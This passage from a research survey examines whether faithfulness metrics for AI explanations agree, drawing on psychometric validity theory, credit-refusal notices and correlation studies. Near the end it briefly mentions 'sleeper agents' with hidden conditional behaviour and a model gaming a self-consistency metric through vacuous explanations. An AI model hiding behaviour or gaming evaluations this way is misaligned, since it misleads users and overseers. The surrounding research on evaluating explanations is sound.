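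Method variance can also make a correlation too low. Conway gives the example of a study that compares employees' ratings of their supervisor with an index of financial success. The two measures probably share no method, but each contains irrelevant variation of its own, which weakens the correlation between them. Podsakoff and colleagues cite Cote and Buckley's rule that method effects inflate a correlation if the methods correlate more strongly than the two measures would without those effects, and deflate it if the methods correlate less strongly.

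In the worked example, two measures of the same trait would correlate 0.25 ÷ 0.51, or 0.49, without method variance. With unrelated methods they correlate only 0.25, about half as much. With methods correlated at 0.5 they correlate 0.495, because the inflation from related methods almost exactly cancels the dilution from method variance. Charles Lance, also on the panel, reports a similar cancellation in real data on life satisfaction, where random error caused the dilution. The observed same-method correlations averaged 0.30, and the estimated correlations between the traits averaged 0.29. A low correlation between a text-perturbation metric and an unlearning metric would therefore not be enough to show that either one fails to measure faithfulness.

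Statistically controlling for a suspected bias can discard valid variance. Conway gives the example of negative affect, a tendency towards bad moods, which many researchers removed from measures of stress as a nuisance even though it may be part of how stress works. Adjusting for question difficulty could cause the same problem with chains of thought. If models depend more on written reasoning when a task is hard, as Lanham and colleagues suggested, a faithfulness score adjusted for difficulty would lose some of what it was supposed to measure.

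With the average variance shares that Podsakoff and colleagues report, measurements of the same trait by two unrelated methods would correlate at 0.41. This would exceed the correlation between different traits measured by the same method only if the traits themselves correlated below about 0.41. A faithfulness metric with the same shares as the average psychological measure could therefore pass this test against answer correctness and fail it against plausibility, depending on how often faithful explanations are also convincing.

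## Whether different faithfulness metrics define the same quantity

A low correlation between two faithfulness metrics is evidence against them only if researchers intend both to measure the same quantity, which the shared name does not guarantee. DeYoung and colleagues introduced comprehensiveness to check whether a rationale includes every feature needed for the prediction, and sufficiency to check whether it contains enough information to produce the prediction. They called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

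### One model, two best explanations

Suppose a model's score depends on three features of an input. The score is 0.6 if *a* or *b* is present (having both adds nothing), plus 0.4 if *c* is present. All three are present, so the score is 1.0. An explanation can name only one feature.

| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
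|---|---|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| {*c*} | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The explanation {*a*} does better on sufficiency because *a* alone preserves more of the score. The explanation {*c*} does better on comprehensiveness because *b* can fully replace *a*, but nothing can replace *c*. Random error does not cause this disagreement, and we know exactly how the model works.

The two metrics still disagree when an explanation can include two features. Keeping only {*a*, *c*} preserves the whole score, so no pair does better on sufficiency, but the best pair on comprehensiveness is {*a*, *b*}, whose removal lowers the score by 0.6.

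Real images contain the same kind of redundancy. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) describes a pixel surrounded by others of the same colour, which may be among the most useful pixels to add to a blank image but also among the safest to remove from a complete one. The paper concludes that evaluations that add or remove pixels in different orders will sometimes unavoidably conflict.

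Metrics for text can also conflict. The decision-flip metric measures the fraction of the top-ranked tokens a researcher must remove before the model changes its decision, and a lower fraction is better. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites a comparison in which the explanations that scored best on this metric could score worst on sufficiency.

### Rank non-equivalence

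Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if they rank two explanations in opposite orders for some model and input. The three-feature model shows that sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent.

Their own proof also covers infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts the change in the model's score when the input is perturbed. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes, so zero is best. In their four-feature example, one attribution exactly predicted the effect of removing each single feature, so its infidelity was zero. But when they reduced each attribution to its top two features, it ranked last of the three attributions on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The model was ordinary in that adding a feature never lowered its score.

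Two metrics count as rank-non-equivalent if they order a single pair of explanations differently, even on an invented model. They could still agree on 99 of every 100 pairs that researchers meet in practice. The proof therefore shows that the formulas differ, but not how often the difference matters.

### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To locate the differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each metric as a combination of three choices, which they call its specification. The first is a set of comparisons, meaning altered inputs x′ to set beside the original input x. The second is an assessment rule, which states what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour. The third is an aggregation rule, usually an average, for combining the assessments:

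faithfulness score = aggregate, over the comparisons x′, of the assessment of s(x) and s(x′)

Comprehensiveness uses a single altered input, the one without the rationale, and measures how much the model's score for the explained output falls. Infidelity uses many perturbed inputs and averages the squared error in predicting the change in score from the attribution. The average is negated here so that higher is better.

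Shanklin and colleagues call this general formula the faithfulness functional. They accept a rewritten metric only if it ranks every pair of explanations as the original does. They also require that the assessment use nothing from the model except its scores on the original and altered inputs. Eight metrics from the literature fit, and they fall into three groups:

| Group | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Metrics |
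|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution's numbers predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity; faithfulness correlation (replace random sets of features and correlate the score drops with the summed attributions) |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the score | Comprehensiveness; area over the perturbation curve (average the score drops as top-ranked features go); prediction gap on important features (add noise to them and average the size of the change) |
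| Retained support and invariance | The identified features support a high score alone, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency; insertion (restore top-ranked pixels to a blurred image and average the scores); prediction gap on unimportant features (add noise to them and look for little change) |

Metrics in the same group can still disagree. The decision-flip metric, which was not among the eight, tests dependence, as comprehensiveness does. In the three-feature model, suppose the decision flips when the score falls below 0.5. Removing features in the order *a*, *b*, *c* flips it after two removals, while the order *c*, *a*, *b* takes three, so the decision-flip metric favors the first order. Comprehensiveness averaged over the top one and top two features favors the second, at 0.40 versus 0.30. A metric's group therefore indicates roughly what it tests, but the exact comparisons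 it makes also matter.

### Concept, specification or indicator

Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons why metrics with the same name might disagree.

Researchers may hold rival concepts of faithfulness. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes fairness as essentially contested, meaning that people understand it in different and sometimes conflicting ways. Rival concepts of faithfulness would differ over which facts about the model matter. One might require the model's internal computation to work as the explanation describes, while another might require only that removing the features named in the explanation lowers the model's score.

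Researchers may instead share a concept but specify it differently. They agree that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model, but they test different claims. Or they may share both concept and specification but use different indicators, which are imperfect procedures for measuring the same quantity, such as two approximations to the same set of comparison inputs. Disagreement is plain evidence of measurement error only in this last case.

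Shanklin and colleagues argue that differences in specification best explain why the eight metrics disagree. All eight use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs to evaluate an explanation, which suggests a common standard of accuracy. The rewritten metrics also reproduce the originals exactly, so they differ from one another in the quantity each defines.

Both points are weaker than they look. The eight metrics share a standard partly because the entry conditions excluded any metric that judged explanations by anything other than those scores. Exact reproduction is also weak evidence that the metrics measure different things. Two anxiety questionnaires can have different questions and different scoring formulas, both of which can be written down exactly, and psychologists may still treat them as indicators of one trait.

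A more convincing argument, which does not depend on the formulas, is that these explanations don't come with a specified meaning, so someone has to choose a reading before their accuracy can be judged. A highlighted sentence might mean "the prediction depended on this" or "this would have been enough for the prediction". In the three-feature model, {*a*} is a poor answer under the first reading and the best single-feature answer under the second. An attribution has even more possible readings, since its numbers could be predictions of score changes or just a ranking.

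### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues think the intended use of an explanation can justify the choice of metric, and they try this out on US credit refusals. The official interpretation of the rules requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but it prescribes no single procedure for selecting the principal reasons.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons a lender states in a notice to a credit applicant, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a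 fixed length, this selects the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. The procedure therefore assumes a particular specification of faithfulness, including a choice of reference profile.

The bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every predictor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and to show applicants where they fell short of qualifying. One of the regulator's examples compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. This part of the argument for a threshold profile is persuasive, and the bank's procedure already permits one.

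They could not settle how to treat interacting factors. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet lowering credit use alone would remove the full 4 points, while fixing one of the listed factors would remove at most 3. If the lender had the credit-use figure wrong, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it.

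Applying the two rationale metrics to this example shows what is at stake. The applicant's score is 9.5 above the reference.

| Reasons given | Fall in score if these factors change to the reference values | Fall in score if all the others change |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and credit use | 7 | 6.5 |

The middle column shows comprehensiveness, on which the second notice scores better. The last column shows sufficiency, where lower is better, and the bank's choice scores better. In this example two factors have an effect only together, whereas in the three-feature model either of two features was enough. Both patterns can make the metrics disagree about which explanation is better.

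Correcting factors one at a time is not reliable in general. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the penalty is attributed to neither. The regulations don't resolve this, because they don't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

The credit case supports a modest version of the argument, that the use of an explanation can rule out some specifications without singling one out. Any justification also applies only to its own context. *Position* (2025), which treats evaluating generative AI as a social-science measurement problem, argues that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use a measure in a new context. A developer looking for an irrelevant feature that misled a model may need a different metric than a rejected borrower does.

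### Chains of thought

The eight metrics apply to attributions and rationales, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to these two kinds of explanation. Their formula also requires a fixed model, so it cannot express ROAR, a metric for image models that removes features and retrains the model, or the unlearning metric of Tutek and colleagues.

Part of the argument probably carries over to chains of thought, even though they are written in sentences and so seem to make explicit claims. "13, because 25 plus 144 is 169" could be an account of the calculation that produced the answer, or merely a justification for it. Even if it is an account, it is unclear whether it is supposed to mention every influence. Early answering tests whether the answer depends on the written text, a hint test checks whether the text mentions an influence, and unlearning tests whether the answer depends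 on stored knowledge. A model could rely heavily on its written steps while leaving out the hint that shaped them.

For chains of thought, it is harder to dismiss the possibility that metrics rest on different concepts of faithfulness. Someone who thinks faithfulness concerns the model's internal computation may not accept any result from editing text, however careful the experiment. Parcalabescu and Frank raise this kind of objection when they argue that such tests measure self-consistency. A poor correlation between a contextual and a parametric metric could therefore reflect different concepts of faithfulness, different specifications, or measurement error.

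### Which metrics should agree

Two procedures for the same specification should agree closely once researchers allow for random error. If they don't, at least one is a poor indicator. Metrics with different specifications may also have to agree under certain conditions, and for comprehensiveness and sufficiency simple algebra gives the condition. If a rationale does not interact with the rest of the input, its two scores satisfy

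sufficiency + comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(blank)

where s(blank) is the score with every feature removed. The right-hand side is the same for every rationale. Among rationales that satisfy the equation, a higher comprehensiveness therefore means an equally lower sufficiency, and since low sufficiency is good, the two metrics must give identical rankings.

In the three-feature model, the scores for {*c*} add up to 0.6 + 0.4, the full 1.0. Those for {*a*} add up to only 0.4, because *b* duplicates what *a* does. In the credit example, the scores for the notice with missed payments and inquiries add up to 9.5, while those for the notice with credit use add up to 13.5, because the interaction counts in both scores. A reversal between the two metrics can occur only if at least one of the rationales does not satisfy the equation. Researchers who already have both scores can find such rationales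 with one more query, on the blank input.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a set of features sufficient if keeping only that set leaves the output close to the original, and necessary if removing it brings the output close to a baseline. If "close" means less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline, and adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, then any sufficient set and any necessary set must share at least one feature. If they shared none, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set intact, so the output would have to be close to both the original and the baseline, which is impossible under this definition of "close".

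If "close" means within 0.4 in the three-feature model, {*a*} is sufficient. The set {*c*}, which shares no feature with {*a*}, is not necessary, because removing it leaves a score of 0.6. The set {*a*, *b*} is necessary, and it contains *a*. So although the two metrics rank {*a*} and {*c*} in opposite orders, only {*a*} meets the standard of the metric that ranks it higher. A sufficient set and a necessary set with no features in common would suggest that the metrics remove features inconsistently, or that extra features in the model undo the effect of a sufficient set.

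| Relation between two metrics | Agreement to expect |
|---|---|
| Same specification, different procedures | High, after allowing for random error |
| Different specifications with a known link, such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency | High where features contribute independently, lower where they duplicate or depend on one another |
| Different specifications with no known link, such as early answering and hint tests | No prediction, so a low correlation does not count against either |

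The same paper combines the two standards into a weighted sum, but the weight is another choice. In the three-feature model, {*a*, *c*} is the best pair when sufficiency gets more than a third of the weight, and {*a*, *b*} is best when it gets less.

### Testing the excuse

A researcher could explain away any failed correlation between metrics as a difference in specification. The physicist Percy Bridgman held in 1927 that, strictly speaking, each set of measuring operations defines its own concept. On that view, a low correlation would never count as a failure to converge, because no two metrics would measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske rejected this view for the psychology of their day and asked only for some convergence between dissimilar procedures. By their standard, each specification of faithfulness needs two dissimilar indicators of its own. Someone who says that comprehensiveness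 measures dependence and need not correlate with sufficiency should be able to show that it correlates with another measure of dependence.

An experiment on images shows that differences in specification can be a misleading explanation for disagreement between metrics. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann et al., 2022) compared two ways of scoring eight attribution techniques. One tested dependence by removing the most relevant pixels first and looking for a sharp fall in accuracy. The other tested retained support by removing the least relevant pixels first and looking for little change. When the removed pixels were painted a fixed colour and the classifier was retrained, the two rankings of the techniques had a correlation of −0.01. The tests' different specifications might seem to explain this disagreement.

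They then changed only how they filled in the missing pixels, replacing each with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made the removal harder to detect. The correlation rose to 0.61. One technique, which had ranked last of four related ones in the dependence test and first in the other, now ranked first in both. Most of the original disagreement therefore came from a fault in the procedure.

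Rong and colleagues attribute the fault to the shape of the removed area. If a technique highlights the object in a picture, the shape of the painted patch can reveal what the object was. A classifier given only the patches reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent on full images. Without retraining, the classifier could not learn to use these shapes, yet agreement still rose from 0.01 to 0.58, probably because the images looked more natural.

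The eight techniques were variants of only two, and both tests used the same filling, so some of the 0.61 may be shared method variance. Rong and colleagues also doubt that perfect agreement is desirable, because a technique may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels. A difference in specification could explain the remaining gap, but not a disagreement that disappears when the filling changes.

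Here the filling only stood in for "absent", so changing it changed the indicator. Shanklin and colleagues concede that changing the reference for removed features can change either the indicator or the specification. In the credit case, replacing an average approved applicant with one near the threshold alters what the borrower learns from the notice, so it changes the specification. A workable rule is that a change affects the specification if the person using the explanation would understand the claim differently afterward.

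Metrics can also agree for reasons other than measuring the same quantity. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that image metrics which alter pixels step by step tended to rank explanation techniques alike, even though some used insertion and others deletion, which test different claims. Metrics designed to fix particular weaknesses in these procedures gave notably different rankings. If the claim under test determined the ranking, one would expect insertion and deletion to disagree more, and the newer metrics to agree more with the procedures they correct. The shared procedure may affect the ranking more than the group to which a metric belongs.

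The best safeguard is to predict how the metrics will disagree before looking at their correlations. Suppose a film review contains one damning sentence, and a researcher adds a paraphrase of it elsewhere. If comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ because of redundancy, the original sentence's comprehensiveness should fall sharply while its sufficiency barely changes. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length should have little effect on either score. If the metrics disagree just as much after the neutral addition, or on reviews with no detectable redundancy, the difference in how they are specified does not explain their disagreement.

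If two faithfulness metrics measure different quantities, a result on one cannot replicate a result on the other, and an average of the two has no clear meaning. A developer whose explanation has a sufficiency score near zero can then say that the highlighted text was enough for the prediction, but not that the explanation is faithful in general.

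## Correlation studies of explanation metrics

Several research groups have scored the same explanations with more than one metric and correlated the scores. The most thorough of these studies date from 2019 to 2024. Those that examined individual metrics most closely used very small models, so their exact values are now mainly of historical interest. Their designs are still instructive because newer studies have the same gaps.

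### Images as raters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne et al., 2019) uses statistics from psychological testing. It treats an image classifier as the person being tested, each explanation technique as one test in a battery, and a faithfulness metric as the way the tests are scored. It treats each image as a rater who gives the whole battery, so each image produces a ranking of the techniques.

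The classifier was a small network that sorted tiny photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes with 86 per cent accuracy. The experiment used all 10,000 test images, four attribution techniques and an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in an image without using the classifier. The edge detector's heatmaps can therefore be faithful only by chance.

Two of the three metrics delete up to 100 pixels in sequence, one starting with the most relevant and the other with the least relevant, and average the fall in the classifier's output. The third changes one pixel at a time and correlates the change in output with the pixel's importance in the heatmap. Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour or with random colours.

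To see whether the images agreed about the techniques, they calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the techniques rank in the same order on every image, and 0 means that the rankings agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for most-relevant-first deletion with the average colour, partly because the edge detector's rank was more consistent across images than the ranks of the real techniques. Without the edge detector, the value fell to 0.37, and for the single-pixel metric it was 0.04.

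These values are a good reason not to choose a technique for a new image by its average score, but they are weaker evidence that the metrics are faulty. Human raters who disagree about one patient can't all be right, whereas rankings should differ between images if a technique describes the classifier's treatment of some images better than others, as it may. Random colours lowered the best alpha for most-relevant-first deletion from 0.48 to 0.22. Tomsett and colleagues considered repeat testing irrelevant because the classifier and the techniques are deterministic, but the random colours are not, so scoring every image twice would have shown how much of that fall was noise.

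They also checked whether the techniques' scores rose and fell together from image to image. Without the edge detector, the average correlation was 0.47 to 0.67 for most-relevant-first deletion and 0.13 to 0.18 for the single-pixel metric. They treat high correlations as a sign of reliability, but if four techniques with different heatmaps all score well on the same images, the score may depend mostly on how easily the classifier loses confidence in those images.

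The third statistic bears most directly on validity. It correlates two metrics across images for a single technique.

| Metrics compared | Lowest and highest correlation over the five kinds of heatmap |
|---|---|
| Single-pixel and most-relevant-first | 0.00 to 0.34 |
| Single-pixel and least-relevant-first | −0.22 to −0.09 |
| Most-relevant-first and least-relevant-first | 0.11 to 0.77 |
| Most-relevant-first with average colour and with random colours | 0.57 to 0.77 |

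Tomsett and colleagues treat the negative correlations as a further inconsistency. However, low scores are good when the least relevant pixels are deleted first, and they don't mention reversing that scale. If the correlations use raw scores, the negative values indicate weak agreement, and the 0.77 between the two deletion orders for the technique SHAP indicates strong disagreement. This could happen because both tests measure the loss in predicted probability. An image whose classification is easily disturbed loses probability whichever pixels are deleted, which is a good result when the most relevant pixels are deleted first and a bad one when the least relevant are.

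The two deletion orders gave roughly opposite rankings of the techniques when scores were averaged over all images. SHAP and a simpler gradient-based technique led when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. When the least relevant were deleted first, the edge detector was among the best and the gradient-based technique came last. Tomsett and colleagues attribute this partly to the heatmaps. Edge-like heatmaps give low importance to large patches of plain colour, which can be painted over with little loss of information. SHAP and the gradient-based technique give some pixels negative importance, and the test deleted the most negative ones first. The classifier was over 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so these pixels cannot have counted for much against its answer. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80 per cent or less, the two techniques did better than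 random deletion.

They concluded that the metrics do not necessarily measure the same underlying concept, and stressed that results from one model and one dataset can only illustrate the problem. They were right to be cautious, because low correlations could also come from faulty pixel replacement or from differences in what each metric is meant to test.

Later work raised the agreement between images but did not settle what the scores measure. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, arranged four photographs in a square, two of them from the class to be explained, and scored how well the heatmap's positive and negative importance fell on the right photographs. On squares drawn from the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset, alpha was between 0.49 and 0.85, but the ranking of the techniques still depended on the metric. Fresz and colleagues also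 point out that a technique could get a perfect score by marking a single pixel, which would not be a useful explanation.

### A complete matrix

The procedure for applying Campbell and Fiske's matrix to automatic metrics comes largely from Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who studied text generation rather than explanations in *Evaluation Metrics*. They first run each metric twice on the same outputs and check that its scores are consistent across different parts of the dataset. They then compare correlations within and between the qualities being measured.

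Their demonstration used 1,700 news summaries generated by 17 models. Three experts rated every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts serve as the methods, and because each rated all four qualities, the matrix contains every kind of correlation that Campbell and Fiske called for.

This completeness makes it possible to check for a halo effect. Coherence ratings by different experts correlated between 0.69 and 0.81, but a single expert's ratings for coherence and relevance correlated almost as highly, between 0.65 and 0.71. A halo effect explains little of this overlap, because one expert's coherence ratings and another expert's relevance ratings also correlated 0.65 on average, compared with 0.67 for the same expert. The overlap therefore comes from something common to all three experts. The two qualities may go together in these summaries, or the experts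 may all have understood the instructions in a way that didn't clearly separate them.

G-Eval, an automatic judge that prompts a language model to score each quality separately, distinguished the qualities less well. With GPT-4 as the judge, its coherence scores correlated 0.65 with the experts' ratings of coherence, but 0.75 with their ratings of fluency and of relevance. Its scores for different qualities often correlated above 0.70 with one another. Someone who saw only the 0.65 correlation might have accepted the coherence scores as a measure of coherence.

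### The matrix applied to concepts

*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) applies the matrix most directly to explanations. Its concepts are directions in a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers h that the model computes at each token. A concept with direction v is active to the extent that h points along v. Some concepts are single neurons, and others come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to break hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

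Li and colleagues sampled 100 concepts of each kind from the middle layer of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They scored the concepts on ten batches of text totaling about 328,000 tokens.

Each faithfulness metric disturbs a concept and averages the resulting change in the model's output. One way to disturb a concept is to remove it:

new h = h − (v·h ÷ v·v) × v

This subtracts the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. The other way nudges h very slightly towards v. There are four ways to measure the change in output, and crossing them with the two kinds of disturbance gives eight possible metrics:

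| Change in output | Remove the concept | Nudge towards the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (how badly the model predicts the next token) | Kept | Dropped as unreliable |
| Whole distribution over possible next tokens | Kept | Not computed, because too slow |
| Score of the token the model predicted | Kept | Kept |
| Score of the token that actually came next | Kept | Kept |

The comparison trait was readability, meaning how easily people can understand a concept. This is related to but different from plausibility, since a reader may understand an explanation and find it unconvincing. Most of the readability measures score how similar in meaning a concept's most strongly associated words are. Three people rated input words as a check, and the best of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.56 with their ratings.

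Li and colleagues required a reliability of at least 0.9. Four measures fell short: the loss-based nudging metric in the table, two readability measures that count how often words occur together, and a readability score from GPT-4 that varied too much between runs.

Kendall's tau correlations averaged about 0.5 among the remaining faithfulness metrics and ranged from 0.0 to 0.3 between those metrics and readability. Kendall's tau is the proportion of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the proportion they put in opposite orders, so a tau of 0.5 means that two metrics agree on which of two concepts is more faithful three times out of four. If the scores were normally distributed, a tau of 0.5 would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, so these values look lower than the equivalent Pearson correlations would.

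Correlations were similar in other layers and in GPT-2, another small model, usually differing by less than 0.1. Li and colleagues consider the low correlations with readability a sign that the two traits are distinct.

The matrix can't quite support that reading, because no method measures both traits. All the faithfulness metrics disturb the hidden state, and all the surviving readability measures compare words. The matrix therefore lacks correlations between different traits measured the same way, which are the hardest comparison in Campbell and Fiske's criteria. Suppose the faithfulness metrics contained no information about faithfulness, and about 71 per cent of the variance in each came from how strongly the model reacts to any disturbance. If the scores were normally distributed, the metrics would still have a tau of about 0.5 with one another and zero with readability.

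Agreement was higher between metrics that shared a disturbance or a measure of change. Six faithfulness metrics make 15 pairs, and nine of these share one or the other. In two more, one metric uses the predicted token and the other uses the token that came next. Li and colleagues say these tokens are often the same in a well-trained model. That leaves four pairs of clearly dissimilar metrics. Their correlations are probably lower than the average of 0.5, and would be better evidence about convergent validity.

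Mixing two kinds of concept may also have raised the correlations. The sparse autoencoder's concepts scored higher on average than single neurons on every representative measure that Li and colleagues compared. If two metrics always placed the autoencoder's 100 concepts above the 100 neurons but ordered the concepts at random within each kind, their tau over all 200 concepts would be 0.50. The real separation cannot have been this complete on every measure, or faithfulness and readability would have correlated at 0.5 too. Calculating the correlations separately for neurons and autoencoder concepts would be an easy way to check whether mixing them raised the correlations.

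A more basic worry is that all six metrics measure how much a concept affects the output, and none uses the description that a person or language model gives the concept. If someone labelled a concept about compass directions "words about cooking", its faithfulness scores would not change. Even perfect agreement between the metrics would therefore not show that the descriptions users read are an accurate account of the model.

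Newer comparisons of faithfulness with human judgement have the same gap in their design. *ICE* (2026) compares a faithfulness score with how well explanations match the words that people marked as important. For three language models on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, all correlations were between -0.04 and 0.04. The faithfulness score therefore isn't just a measure of agreement with people. But it is calculated by disturbing the input, while agreement is calculated by comparing word lists, so the difference in method could also explain why the two are unrelated.

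The opposite problem occurs when the scores are computed in nearly the same way. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the faithfulness of chains of thought across languages, scores each intervention in three ways and reports correlations of at least 0.67 between them. Two of the scores, the change in a probability and the change in its logarithm, had rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. These correlations are useful evidence that the paper's conclusions don't depend on the choice of scale, but they are evidence of reliability rather than validity because all three scores come from the same intervention.

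### Tests of language-model explanations

Studies of natural-language explanations have mostly compared the verdicts of different tests rather than computing a correlation matrix. Parcalabescu and Frank ran the existing tests and their own, CC-SHAP, on 11 open language models and five tasks. Earlier studies had used different models and data, which made their results hard to compare.

Test results differed widely even on the same models and data. CC-SHAP agreed most with a counterfactual-edit test. In that test, a helper model inserts words that change the answer, and the explanation fails if it doesn't mention them. Chat-tuned models scored as more self-consistent than their base versions. The results were inconclusive on whether model size had an effect.

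A test's construction can affect its results. In a test by Atanasova and colleagues, researchers turn the explanation into a new input and count the explanation as unfaithful if the model changes its answer. The test flagged up to 14 per cent of explanations on e-SNLI but up to 40 per cent on ComVE, a dataset about statements that defy common sense. The counterfactual-edit test found no such gap between the two datasets. Parcalabescu and Frank connect the difference to the hand-written rules for building the new inputs, which are specific to each dataset. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, that would be method variance.

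Disagreement is just as common in recent results. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass-or-fail faithfulness metrics to explanations of answers to commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed 48 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 36 per cent for a Mistral model to 54 per cent for the larger of two Llama models.

A disagreement rate can mislead, because two metrics that pass almost everything will often agree by chance. But the paper also reports how many disagreements went each way, which puts an upper limit on the correlation. For the smaller Llama model, 117 of about 310 explanations passed only the first metric and 45 passed only the second. The correlation cannot be higher than about 0.01, however the remaining cases divide between passing both and failing both. The same limit holds for the larger Llama model and GPT-4o mini, but for the Mistral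 model the correlation could be as high as 0.30. On three of the four models, knowing the result of one metric would barely help predict the result of the other.

Parcalabescu and Frank expected the tests to disagree because each sets up a different situation. They argue more broadly that such tests measure only self-consistency, since consistent outputs could conceal a very different process. As an example, they mention "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions.

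Other researchers accept the description but don't share the pessimism. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) measures faithfulness by self-consistency. If a model says certain words were important, it should be unable to make the same prediction without them. On sentiment classification, the most faithful kind of explanation by this standard differed between Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon models. The argument for such a check is that an explanation often implies how the model will behave, and it is informative if the model behaves otherwise, whatever its internal process was.

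Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, treat faithful chains of thought as one form of self-consistency. They consider a chain of thought faithful if the factors listed in it as decisive explain how the answer changes when someone changes those factors. They suggest training models for this, but warn that a model could satisfy a consistency metric by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. An explanation such as "I considered all the information provided" is consistent with almost any behaviour and gives the user no information.

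The reply works well for tests of specific claims. If an explanation names a word as decisive and deleting the word has no effect, the explanation has a problem, unless another word did the same job. The reply works less well for general measures of consistency, because even the claim that self-consistency is *necessary* is open to question. CC-SHAP is based on the assumption that the input tokens should contribute similarly to an answer and to its explanation. But a model might ignore an irrelevant sentence and then truthfully report, "I ignored the sentence about the weather." That sentence contributed nothing to the answer but a good deal to the explanation, so the accurate report would get a lower score.

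The dispute is about discriminant validity, specifically whether the tests measure faithfulness as distinct from self-consistency. Correlating the existing tests with one another cannot resolve it, because good self-consistency tests could correlate strongly without any of them measuring faithfulness. Sun reaches a similar view based on the variety of assumptions behind these tests, and calls their validation an open problem.

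### Ratings from a single questionnaire

Traits are also hard to separate in questionnaires about explanations. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) reported a study with 166 online shoppers. Participants compared two explanations of why an AI system had classified a product review as genuine or fake, one with highlighted words and one written by ChatGPT. They did this for six reviews.

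Participants answered thirteen questions about understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort required). They answered each on a five-point scale from "much better" for the written explanation to "much better" for the highlighting.

Judged only on convergence, the questionnaire succeeded, because the questions within each group agreed well. On average, the quality that each group was supposed to measure accounted for between 59% (persuasiveness) and 79% (cognitive load) of the variance in the answers, above the usual minimum of 50%.

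It then failed the checks for discriminant validity. One of these, the Fornell–Larcker criterion, requires the correlation between two qualities to be lower than the square root of each quality's average variance extracted. For satisfaction and understandability, the square roots were 0.87 and 0.84, but the two qualities correlated at about 0.99. Trust and decision support correlated at 0.96. Only cognitive load was distinct from the other qualities, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.35.

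These estimates are corrected for random error. Given the reliabilities of the two scales, the uncorrected correlation between satisfaction and understandability would be about 0.86, which is still very high for qualities that are supposed to be different.

Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect, and the questionnaire's design made one easy to produce. Participants who preferred the written explanations could express that preference in every answer without considering the qualities separately. The comparative format made this worse because participants had to state a preference each time.

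Cognitive load seems to count against this explanation, since the same people rated it on the same scale, but the reversed wording of its questions might account for some of its apparent distinctness. They were the only questions for which a bad explanation earned the higher rating. Participants who favoured the written explanation therefore had to switch to the other end of the scale, and some may not have noticed. After the researchers reversed the scores, such careless answering would lower the correlations with cognitive load, while a halo effect would raise them.

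The qualities may also really overlap, since shoppers may be satisfied with an explanation *because* they understand it. But the study compared only two kinds of explanation, and most participants liked one of them better on every count. Two kinds may have been too few to separate qualities that can differ. For example, a dense but reliable technical report might increase trust while being hard to understand.

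The shared questionnaire is therefore a plausible cause of the high correlations, but the data can't show how much it contributed. Finding out would require a second method of measuring at least two of the qualities. Researchers could measure understanding with a quiz about the system and decision support by how many fake reviews people catch. They could also collect ratings for a larger set of explanations, with one group of participants rating trust and another rating understandability, so that no individual's general preference could affect both ratings.

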